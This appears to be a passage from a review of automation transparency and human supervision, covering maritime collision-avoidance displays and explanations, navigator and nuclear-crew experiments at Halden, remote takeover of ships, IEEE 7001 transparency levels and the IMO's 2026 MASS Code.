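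The display adds these layers in a different order from the stages. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The minimum display therefore shows the planned action. The next version adds the analysis behind it, and the fullest adds the input data. The SAT model similarly starts with the proposed action and then adds the reasoning.

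In one example, two ships approach each other head-on. The minimum display draws the supervised ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three steps of six minutes, and shows that it will give way by turning 12 degrees to starboard (right). The second version marks the approaching ship in red and, in orange, another ship that matters only during the turn. It also shows where the supervised ship has room to manoeuvre and the factors the software used to choose a safe speed. The third version puts a green circle around every detected object and lists the state of the sensors.

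Although the circles come last, they may reveal the most dangerous kind of error. If the software has missed a fishing boat, the planned track and the risk picture will both look reasonable. A navigator who sees a radar echo without a circle around it, or a boat on the camera that is missing from the display, can tell that the plan doesn't take it into account. To notice this, the navigator needs the raw radar picture or the video to compare with the circles.

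### From a literature review to 34 navigators

Before testing these displays, van de Merwe reviewed earlier experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). The team searched three databases for experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers, read 59 in full and kept 17. Nine of the 17 concerned military tasks, mostly with drones or ground troops, and none concerned ships.

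Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised the system. The results varied with the task, the kind of system, and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. The review gives little information about the size of the benefits because it counts how many studies found an improvement, a decline or no effect.

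Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes the work that followed. Researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they need to avoid a collision and what they would need to supervise software that does it. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) then sorts this information into the layers.

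A navigator with five years' experience built 70 traffic situations in a simulator, and two other navigators checked whether they were realistic. The ship could turn in any direction in the low-complexity situations, while obstacles such as a buoy or another vessel limited its options in the high-complexity ones. The ship was never in direct conflict with more than one other vessel, and none of the situations included bad weather or technical failures.

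*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment, in which 34 navigators interpreted 16 situations with four levels of transparency. Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. The thesis describes this as an effect on task performance, but the delay is a disadvantage for a navigator in a hurry.

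Whatever the level of transparency, complex traffic raised the navigators' workload, slowed their comprehension and worsened their situation awareness, with one exception. Given enough transparency, their comprehension of the system's reasoning, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, was as good in complex traffic as in simple traffic. The extra information therefore helped most where the reasoning was hardest to guess.

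How much the delay matters depends on the ships' speed and how far apart they are. If the reasoning takes ten seconds longer to read, the gap between two merchant ships approaching head-on, each at 15 knots, shrinks by about 150 metres in that time, which is minor if they are still several kilometres apart. For two fast boats, each doing 34 knots, it shrinks by about 350 metres. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in applying the method to time-critical work.

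The navigators' task was to interpret the display, so the experiment shows how well they understood a proposal but not whether they would have rejected a bad one. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they would. Madsen and colleagues tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator, and measured situation awareness with freeze probes. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, but the layers did not improve situation awareness at all three levels. The team also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A passive navigator will approve whatever the software proposes, so a display that navigators like and understand could still make them less likely to reject a bad proposal.

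### Explaining a manoeuvre by comparison

The most detailed of these displays contains far more than a navigator can read in a hurry. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues try to pick out the one fact that best explains a proposed maneuver. Their explanations are contrastive, like MIRIAM's "why not" answers, and compare the proposed route with one the navigator might have expected.

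The method relies on how the planning software chooses a route. The software simulates many candidates, each with a fixed change of course and speed, and scores each one on seven costs. These cover the risk of collision, compliance with the COLREGs, departures from the original course and speed, and changes from the current manoeuvre. The total cost of a route *r* in a situation *S* is

*φ*(*S*, *r*) = Σ *f*(*S*, *r*),

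where the sum runs over all the costs *f*. The software chooses the route *r*\* with the lowest total. To compare it with an alternative *r*′, the program works out

*f*(*S*, *r*′) − *f*(*S*, *r*\*)

for each cost and bases the explanation on the cost with the largest positive result. If the chosen route has a lower total than the alternative, at least one of its costs must be lower, so the program will always find something to cite.

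Suppose the software proposes a turn to starboard, and the alternative is to stay on course:

| Cost | Turn to starboard | Stay on course | Advantage of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 40 | 38 |
| Rule compliance | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Course deviation | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Total** | **10** | **45** | **35** |

The turn's largest advantage is in collision risk, so the program gives that as the reason. Scores of 2 and 40 mean nothing to a navigator, so the program replaces them with a related measure, how close the ships will come to each other. The navigator might read that the turn keeps the ships 900 metres apart instead of 100.

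Unlike a surrogate model, this method uses the costs that determined the choice, so it can't attribute the manoeuvre to something the planner didn't consider. But errors in the planner's data also affect the explanation, so it won't include a fishing boat that the software hasn't detected.

The method also leaves out what the chosen route gives up. In the example, this is only a detour, which the navigator can see from the courses on the display. Other sacrifices are less visible:

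| Cost | Chosen route | Alternative | Advantage of chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 3 | 25 | 22 |
| Rule compliance | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Course deviation | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **28** | **30** | **2** |

Here too, the explanation mentions only the greater passing distance. The navigator doesn't learn that the chosen route breaks a rule the alternative obeys, or that the two routes were almost tied. If the designers had given rule compliance twice the weight, the software would have chosen the alternative. A second sentence could state the chosen route's biggest disadvantage, and the display could mark close decisions, though both would give the navigator more to read. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares cite a study whose participants considered the variables and weightings behind a recommendation critical to their trust in it.

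The explanation's usefulness also depends on which alternative it compares with the proposal. Jose and colleagues compare the proposal with the original route and with one other candidate, such as the best-scoring route that turns to port (left) or the best-scoring one that slows down. They chose the type of alternative by hand for each encounter. To give the navigator time to read, their program simulates the traffic ahead in five-second steps to find when the software will first depart from its original course or speed, and shows the explanation before the ship reaches that point.

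### Four officers and their objections

Jose and colleagues showed the system to four experienced deck officers. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. The boats were modelled on an eight-metre craft capable of 34 knots. In the simulation, the software had the exact position of every other vessel, and those vessels moved in straight lines without trying to avoid a collision.

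All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two encounters. In the third, with two vessels approaching head-on, three declined. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break a rule. One officer declined the proposal in the fourth encounter.

The third encounter shows a limit of the method that better wording can't fix. The planner compares only routes it can simulate. Its explanation can show that the proposed route is better than the planner's other routes, but not that it is better than what the officers had in mind, which was to call another ship and agree on an unusual manoeuvre. The one officer who accepted the proposal had found the comparison with an alternative helpful in deciding.

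In a questionnaire, the officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the system's reasoning. They were less certain that the explanations contained enough information to base a decision on. Some of this uncertainty may be due to the interface, which lacked the electronic chart, radar plots and camera view that navigators normally have.

The officers' answers about reacting quickly suggested that the explanations added work. One officer had largely ignored them in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request, which would suit both officers. As with AUVs, though, explanations on request help only people who already have doubts. The system would avoid this problem if it showed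 an explanation automatically whenever several ships were involved or two routes were nearly tied.

Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so comparisons with a slower route were unnecessary. Another thought explanations would be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly and leave less room to correct a poor choice.

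The study gives useful design advice but little evidence that explanations improve decisions. Nobody saw the encounters without explanations, there was no agreed right answer, and the officers had as much time as they liked. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

### More compliance without a clear gain in safety

Two larger experiments counted how often people followed a program's advice and measured how far apart the ships passed. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave psychology students a simplified task in which another ship approached from the right. Turning right would normally take the student's ship behind the other one, which is the preferred manoeuvre under the collision regulations. A program called Caskade recommended turning right, turning left or staying on course. The students had eight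 seconds to pause the simulation and choose.

Like the planner in Jose and colleagues' study, Caskade added up penalties for each turn, based on the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and compliance with the regulations. It recommended the turn with the lowest total, which was sometimes a left turn even though that went against the regulations.

In the first experiment, 72 students each completed 40 encounters. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of them and was wrong in four. Transparency in this experiment consisted of telling the students, in the instructions, that Caskade took the regulations into account. Every student was told this. For comparison, Pharmer and colleagues used a 2020 study in which Caskade had ignored the regulations. Both the program's calculations and the instructions differed between the two studies, so the comparison can't show which of them affected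 the results.

Students followed 72 per cent of correct advice to turn, including 82 per cent of advice to turn right and 61 per cent of advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to break a rule if they know that the program has considered the rule. The idea is plausible, but it is unclear how much compliance with left turns increased from the 2020 study, if at all, because they report the earlier figure as 63 per cent in their introduction and 48 per cent in their results.

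The paper also makes contradictory claims about safety. It first reports that greater compliance led to better performance than in 2020, but its general discussion concludes that the ships passed at equivalent distances and that safety did not improve. The experiment is therefore, at best, evidence that the instructions made people follow more of the advice.

Neither compliance nor passing distance is enough by itself to measure how well people supervised Caskade. Compliance is useful only when the advice is right, and these students followed 68 per cent of the wrong advice, almost as much as the 72 per cent of correct advice. When Caskade correctly advised turning, those who followed the advice passed the other ship at an average of 60.7 pixels on the screen, compared with 32.1 for those who rejected it. When it correctly advised staying on course, those who rejected the advice passed further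 away, at 68.9 pixels against 32.9, because they made an unnecessary detour that wasted time.

The second experiment, with 56 students, tested confidence ratings. Half of them saw a percentage beside each recommendation. The program was wrong more often this time, in eight of the 32 turns, and always in the harder encounters, where turning left or right made less difference to the passing distance:

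| Encounter | Correct advice | Confidence shown | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| Difficult | 59% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on the program more in harder encounters. The students relied on it less, probably because they had noticed its mistakes. This was partly sensible, but they also rejected more of the correct advice in difficult encounters than in moderate ones.

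The confidence ratings did not significantly change compliance, trust or passing distance. Students who saw them followed 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 per cent in the other group, but this difference could be chance. The lack of effect may be because the ratings varied too little. The program's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, while its stated confidence varied by at most 15. The ratings made the program look less reliable than it was in easy encounters and more reliable in difficult ones. A student who saw "67 per cent" instead of "77 per cent" had little reason to look more closely. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, labels that stood for 60 and 90 per cent did change how readily people agreed.

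Puzzlingly, students who followed the wrong advice passed the other ship at a distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. If these figures are right, the "wrong" turn usually kept the ships farther apart, so the advice must have been wrong because it caused a detour or broke the regulations. Counting each rejection as a successful intervention would then reward students for bringing the ships closer together.

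The students also rated their trust in Caskade. Trust and compliance correlated at 0.45 in the first experiment, and at 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Squaring these figures shows that trust accounted for only 20 to 45 per cent of the variation in compliance. A company that surveys its navigators' trust will therefore learn rather little about how often they approve the software's proposals.

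### Taking control from the shore

A navigator on the bridge who declines a proposal can look out of the window and steer. An operator ashore has to change from supervising the ship to controlling it remotely, often with less information. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and describe five ways in which a hazard can unfold:

| Who detects the hazard | The software's proposal | What follows |
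|---|---|---|
| The software | The operator approves it | The software carries it out |
| The software | The operator rejects it | The operator takes control |
| The software | It has none | The operator takes control |
| Only the operator | It has none | The operator takes control |
| Nobody | It has none | The hazard goes unnoticed |

Explanations of a proposed manoeuvre can help only in the first two cases. In the third, the operator needs to know at once that the software has no solution, and what it has already ruled out. In the last two, the software hasn't identified the problem, so the operator has to rely on the radar, the cameras and any display of what the software has detected.

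An operator can take over unnecessarily, too early or too late, or fail to take over when needed. Manual control can then lead to further errors, such as a wrong rudder angle or confusion over who is in charge. One study in the review identified about 51 per cent more unsafe scenarios in decisions made under remote control than under supervision. That figure doesn't account for how likely each scenario is, but it suggests that operators should not automatically take over whenever they are in doubt.

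Time is often the main constraint. In the procedure that Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares describe, the software raises an alarm and then has a fixed period to find a solution before the operator has to devise one. Suppose two ships are six nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots, and one of them has to start turning by the time they are two miles apart. That leaves eight minutes, so if the software searches for five minutes and fails, the operator has three. Operators who studied the traffic during the search may manage, but those who waited for a proposal will have to start from nothing. Bainbridge's process operators allowed themselves much longer before taking control.

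Supervising several ships makes this harder. Under one proposal in the review, one operator would supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. When an alarm sounds, there is a one-in-six chance that the operator is already looking at that ship. Otherwise, they may have last checked it as long as 50 minutes earlier. Two ships may also need help at once. If each ship needs 15 minutes of attention once every ten hours on average, there is a 12 per cent chance that one of the other five will need help while the operator is busy. This assumes that problems occur independently, but fog or a failed radio link could affect all six ships together. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares report that monitoring even one uncrewed ship is difficult with current interfaces.

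The same proposal includes a display to help the operator get back into the loop quickly. It has a standard layout for every ship, with coloured alerts for anything that departs from the plan and a short list of possible interventions. The standard layout is sensible because the operator doesn't have to search for the same information in a different place on each ship.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares propose a more elaborate system that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts the detail and timing of its explanations. In an emergency it might give only the recommended action, and add the reasons and alternatives when there is time. This could address the officers' complaint about unnecessary information, but the review presents it as a framework that still needs validation. A missing explanation would also be ambiguous, like a missing message at level 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

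Operators ashore also lose what seafarers call ship sense, the information they get from the ship's motion, its sounds and the view outside. In a simulator test at UiT, the university in Tromsø, an operator avoided another ship first with radar alone and then with radar and a narrow-view camera. With the camera, the operator slowed down and then turned sharply, a more cautious and safer manoeuvre, and said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment. The test shows that the same encounter can lead to different decisions depending on what the operator can see, although a single comparison can't show that cameras make operators safer. An operator whose video has frozen or lost quality may therefore judge a proposal differently from one with a clear picture.

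Simulators are well suited to practising handovers, but they can also teach trainees to rely on systems without questioning them. In one study that Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares describe, 82.5 per cent of cadets and 66.6 per cent of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the systems, yet many kept relying on compromised systems in their first simulations, partly because instructors had set up the simulators and trainees rarely questioned the set-up. Some training exercises should therefore include display faults, such as a vessel that appears on the camera but not among the objects the software has detected.

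## Operators and automation in nuclear control rooms

Operators in a nuclear control room also supervise equipment they can't safely approach, but they rarely lack data. Cables carry readings from sensors all over the plant to a crew of licensed professionals, who interpret them. If a new display doesn't help such a crew, the reason can't be a slow data link or a lack of training.

Many of the relevant experiments took place in a laboratory at Halden, Norway. The research institute that runs it, IFE (2021), says the laboratory has two full-scope simulators, which reproduce an entire plant. Professional crews operate the simulated plant from a control room while researchers control the scenario and watch from a gallery.

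### Small automatic devices and an agent that runs the plant

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews. The first two concerned automatic devices that each act on a small part of the plant. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure, and interlocks block actions that would be dangerous at the time. Limitations and protections keep values within operating and safety limits, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

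With a traditional display, operators had to infer from the plant's readings what the automatic devices were doing. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the component concerned and reported automatic actions in words. It also had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail.

In the third experiment, a program called an agent carried out the procedures usually performed by the crew, bringing the plant from a cold start towards 50 per cent reactor power. Slides by Jamieson, printed in Johnsen (2011), *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, describe what appear to be the same agent and its displays. One display showed the agent's current step, planned activities and alarms, and another divided the start-up procedure into sectors of a circle. When a problem arose, the agent paused, kept the plant in its current state and waited for an operator to press "Continue".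 Crews without these displays had to infer the plant's state from process readings.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues gives these results for the more transparent displays:

| Measure | Automatic devices (experiments 1 and 2) | Plant-wide agent (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Completion of the task | Better | No difference |
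| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

Crews with the agent's displays also checked system information less often.

The improvement in situation awareness is less certain than the improvements in response time and detection, because it alone relies on a questionnaire in which operators rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that this questionnaire may measure confidence instead.

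The wording of the messages may explain why awareness improved in only one of the first two experiments. In experiment 1 the display reported which equipment had failed, and in experiment 2 it could also report why. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe two Halden experiments that are probably the same ones. They report that the first showed no clear effect on how well the crew and the automation performed together but revealed changes that the interface needed, and that the second showed a clear effect. Adding information was apparently not enough until the designers had revised how they presented it. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the stated causes may not fully explain the difference in results.

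### Why the agent's displays helped less

If a tank develops a leak, a controller may open the supply valve further to keep the level constant. The level then looks normal and hides the leak, which is the kind of camouflage Bainbridge warned about. If the display shows beside the valve that the controller has opened it unusually far, an operator already watching that equipment can suspect a leak before the valve reaches its limit.

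The agent's displays mostly showed its progress through a start-up procedure. This helps an operator predict the next step but doesn't reveal a leak that the agent has missed. The information was also on separate displays, so reading it took attention away from the plant.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, cite the agent experiment as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, because the operators did not report a higher workload. The results are also consistent with excessive reliance on the agent, though they don't prove it. According to Jamieson's slides, the displays increased trust in the automation. Crews who trust an agent more may check the plant less and miss more deviations.

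The experiments can't show that the type of automation made the difference, because the agent experiment also changed where the information appeared and changed the operators' job from running the plant to monitoring a program that ran it. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) add that the experiment varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. A fairer comparison would show the agent's actions beside the pumps and valves they affected. If crews still missed more deviations, the placement of the information could not explain the result.

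Skraaning and colleagues also point out that engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In the sense used so far, people can see into the automation. In remote control and computer networks, the word often means that people can see through it, as if it weren't there. To avoid confusion, Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling the first sense "apparency", a term they credit to Sheridan and Verplank.

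The Boeing 737 MAX had invisible automation. Its flight software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The designers assumed that the software would never need human intervention, and the crew manual did not mention it. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they could not understand.

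Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers have little use for a display of its calculations. The need for visibility depends partly on whether a person may have to step in.

### Whether more automation costs awareness

Transparency is one way to deal with the out-of-the-loop problem, but Jamieson and Skraaning also question how general the problem is. Evidence for the problem includes a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. Each study measured performance when the automation worked, and either performance after it failed or situation awareness before the failure.

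In the pooled results, people with more automation performed better and had less work while everything was functioning, but they lost situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies tested professionals in realistic conditions.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in data from a 2002 Halden experiment. Licensed crews carried out procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close.

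| Measure | Predicted effect of more automation | Result at Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Not measured |
| Workload | Lower | No reliable change |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |
| Performance after a failure | Worse | No reliable change |
| Operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | Worse |

The gain in awareness is the most striking result because it is the opposite of the prediction, but it is statistically fragile. In the 2018 slides, the result is *F*(3, 63) = 2.68 with *p* = 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance.

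An earlier experiment in a French simulator found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but it found no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and could ignore the procedure system. The reported statistics suggest that only about six people took part, so the null results are weak evidence that the procedures had no other effects.

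The slides also describe a search for out-of-the-loop episodes in the 2009 agent experiment. The researchers looked for moments when awareness and performance both dropped, then had experts study the video, the simulator logs and the interviews. They found 17 probable episodes but concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, which should have made such a decline more likely. But such a search can miss operators who have lost track of the plant if no failure occurs to reveal it.

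### The reply and what it leaves standing

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raise five objections to the 2002 experiment in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice, such as suggesting a wrong step, but at Halden a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system apparently kept working. A system that helps people manage faults might well improve their handling of a stuck valve, but this wouldn't show how they would cope without the system.

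They also object to the awareness measure, for which operators judged how important various plant readings were in the current situation. An operator may know that a relief valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply in their slides that the measure responded to changes in the scenario and worked well in another Halden experiment. These results are evidence that it measures something real, but not that it measures knowledge of the plant's current state.

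The small number of crews makes the results that showed no change weaker evidence that there was no effect. Wickens and colleagues count eight crews in each condition. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews would give only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, defined as half the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. The effect would have to be more than twice as large for an 80 per cent chance. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that similar experiments at Halden have detected the expected effects, but this answers the concern only if those effects were similar in size to any that these experiments might have missed.

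Wickens and colleagues also object that nobody measured routine performance, so half of the trade-off went untested, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. Operators reported feeling further out of the loop with more automation, as the model predicts. Self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness, but the second objection is fair, because Jamieson and Skraaning can't simply set aside the one measure in which operators were asked about the problem directly.

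Realism is still a strength of Jamieson and Skraaning's work. Wickens and colleagues agree that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they call the model's relevance to such work an open question. The 2002 experiment therefore gives designers a reason not to assume that a result from a simple task will hold for a trained crew, though it doesn't refute the lumberjack effect.

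It is also hard to decide how automated a job is. In the 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic plant scenarios by the number of automatic actions, how long they lasted and how often people had to take over. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. It is much easier to rank four versions of one procedure system than six scenarios in which dozens of devices start and stop.

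### Experiments on failures of the automation itself

Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, gives a broader list of automation failures that bears on the dispute. "Elementary" failures are faults in the automation, such as programming errors or lost power. In "systemic" failures, the automation may work as designed and still cause problems. It may act on faulty sensor readings, mask a broken component, work against another automatic system, or continue its task without detecting that part of the plant has failed.

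On this definition, a stuck valve could count as part of an automation failure if the procedure system failed to detect it and continued as normal. Wickens and colleagues' objection still holds if the system detected the stuck valve and guided the crew correctly.

The Halden group has planned new experiments up to 2026 on how systemic failures affect operators and what might help them. These address the objection that the automation never failed in earlier experiments. They use a simulator of a small modular reactor, a compact type of nuclear plant, and test operators one at a time. Members of a crew can normally notice one another's mistakes, so the results may apply better to a lone supervisor on a ship than to a conventional control room.

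### What could carry over to a vehicle at sea

Reporting what an automatic device is doing, and why, should be useful even over a poor link. If an AUV's depth controller has to keep the nose up to hold depth, the vehicle could use about one byte of a status message to report its average pitch since the last report. The average is better than the pitch at the moment of sending, which might reflect only an ordinary correction. The 72-bit status report described earlier already has a field for the reason.

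The faster responses at Halden depended on rich data that let operators see a change as it happened, compare it with other readings and act immediately. The same display might improve a supervisor's diagnosis if it received a report every ten minutes, but it couldn't make the response nearly as quick.

The agent paused when it had a problem, and this behavior would need changes for use in an AUV. A plant can often stay in a steady state while the crew thinks, but an AUV uses up its battery while it waits, and the "Continue" command may never arrive. Operators at Halden already found it unclear how to proceed when the agent was on hold. An AUV that pauses should therefore report how long it will wait and what it will do if it receives no reply.

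The crews who missed deviations while using the agent's displays also had access to the plant's own readings. They may have missed them because those readings were on a separate display, so an AUV supervisor's screen should show the ship's acoustic fix beside the vehicle's own reports.

Jamieson and Skraaning's finding that operators stayed aware under more automation offers little reassurance to anyone planning a dive. An operator who has lost track of a plant can look up the state of every valve, while a supervisor at sea has to wait for the next message. Their awareness measure does suggest a useful way to divide the work. A team can learn before launch, without an acoustic link, which readings matter in which situations, so only the current values have to come from the vehicle.

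## Rules on what an autonomous vessel must tell people

Designers of AUVs can decide whether to show how hard a vehicle is working to hold its depth, or to announce how long a paused vehicle will wait, unless a rule or a customer requires it. The broadest such rule is IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard for autonomous systems from a professional body for engineers. The most detailed one for vessels is a code for autonomous surface ships that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted in 2026. Both are currently voluntary, and both cover the information people receive much more than how well they understand it.

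### Levels of transparency for different people

IEEE (2021) lists 7001 as an active standard that sets "measurable, testable levels of transparency". *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard and defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, from the system or its designers, in a form meaningful to the recipient. This is broader than the sense used so far, because it includes explanations and even a printed manual.

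The recipients fall into five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, since a certifier may need the source code, while a bystander mainly needs to know that the machine is autonomous. For robots, the draft's levels for users and investigators are, in shortened form:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
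|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, such as a simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions |
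| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The users' levels don't build on one another as the investigators' levels do, so a robot can reach level 4 for users without meeting level 3. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published standard as having five levels for every group, so the working group may have added a fifth level for users after the draft.

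An assessor only has to determine whether each feature is demonstrably present. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with only a good manual could pass. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare statement of compliance misleading and want every assessment to list the level for each group. The standard doesn't set a minimum level for dangerous machines. The draft leaves that choice to an ethical risk assessment of each system.

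Their example of a hospital vacuum cleaner shows how designers might make the choice. The imaginary manufacturer provides a manual and an interactive guide, but neither answers "why" or "what if" questions, because the robot has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. AUV designers could hardly make the same argument, since nobody can see or hear the vehicle at work.

### One AUV against the scale

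Suppose a survey AUV has a display on the ship that shows its depth, battery level and current behaviour. The display alone doesn't meet any of the user levels in the table, which cover manuals, simulations and answers to questions but not live status. With a manual, the AUV reaches level 1. This is odd, given how much live displays helped the nuclear crews at Halden. A customer who specified only "level 3 for users" could receive a vehicle that explains its last turn but doesn't show its remaining charge.

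An on-demand "why" answer, such as MIRIAM's explanation of why a vehicle is spiralling up, reaches level 3. A "what if" answer reaches level 4. For example, before a dive under ice, the supervisor might ask what the AUV would do if it lost its speed measurement 10 kilometres from open water. Learning then that it would try to surface could prevent a loss that a "why" answer after the event would come too late to prevent.

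The levels measure the kind of answer but not its accuracy. Winfield and colleagues exclude false or deceptive information from their definition, yet a surrogate model or a language model can give a false reason without anyone noticing. A customer could add an accuracy test, in which engineers run simulated missions where they know the cause of each manoeuvre and count how often the AUV's answer gives that cause.

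The levels for investigators have a different weakness under water, where even a level 5 log is useless if it stays under an ice shelf with the vehicle. Winfield and colleagues model them on the aircraft flight recorder, which search teams can often recover, but nobody recovered Autosub2 or Ran. Messages that the ship has already received are safe, and if they include a reason code, like the 72-bit report described earlier, they preserve some of the vehicle's decisions and the reasons for them. They would still fall short of level 2, which requires the full sensor readings and actuator outputs, but they might be the only evidence an inquiry has.

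A higher level is not necessarily safer. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make people over-confident in a system, and the experiments on advice about uncrewed vehicles give that concern some support. The standard doesn't specify how designers should provide the answers, and in 2021 some of the higher levels required techniques that were still under development. Winfield and colleagues hope that others will write more precise versions for particular fields. A version for underwater vehicles could start with a level for live status.

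### The status of the MASS Code

The IMO's new rules are the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out most of the timetable, and its *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026) gives the dates of the December meeting.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The IMO adopts the code as a non-mandatory instrument |
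| 1 July 2026 | The code takes effect |
| 14–18 December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee meets to plan an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Work on a mandatory code begins |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

In early December 2026, the code is in effect but is not binding unless a government chooses to apply it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes it as having "entered into force as a non-mandatory code", which can sound more binding than it is.

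Governments also haven't settled how they will collect evidence from the ships that use it. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss this, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Some delegations warned against putting the 2030 date ahead of the quality of the rules.

Michael Kei is a vice-president of ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them. He argues in *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) that attention has moved away from fully uncrewed ships and that the realistic prospect is a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. The new code fits this view because it calls for the mode of operation to be stated for each function in each phase of the voyage, so a ship might navigate autonomously at sea and under remote control near a port. An earlier IMO scheme, as Zhang, Xu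 and Guedes Soares describe it, graded whole ships from A1 to A4.

### What the people in charge must be able to do

The code's text is in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, every ship should have one human master responsible for it at all times. The master may work ashore, but has to be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it.

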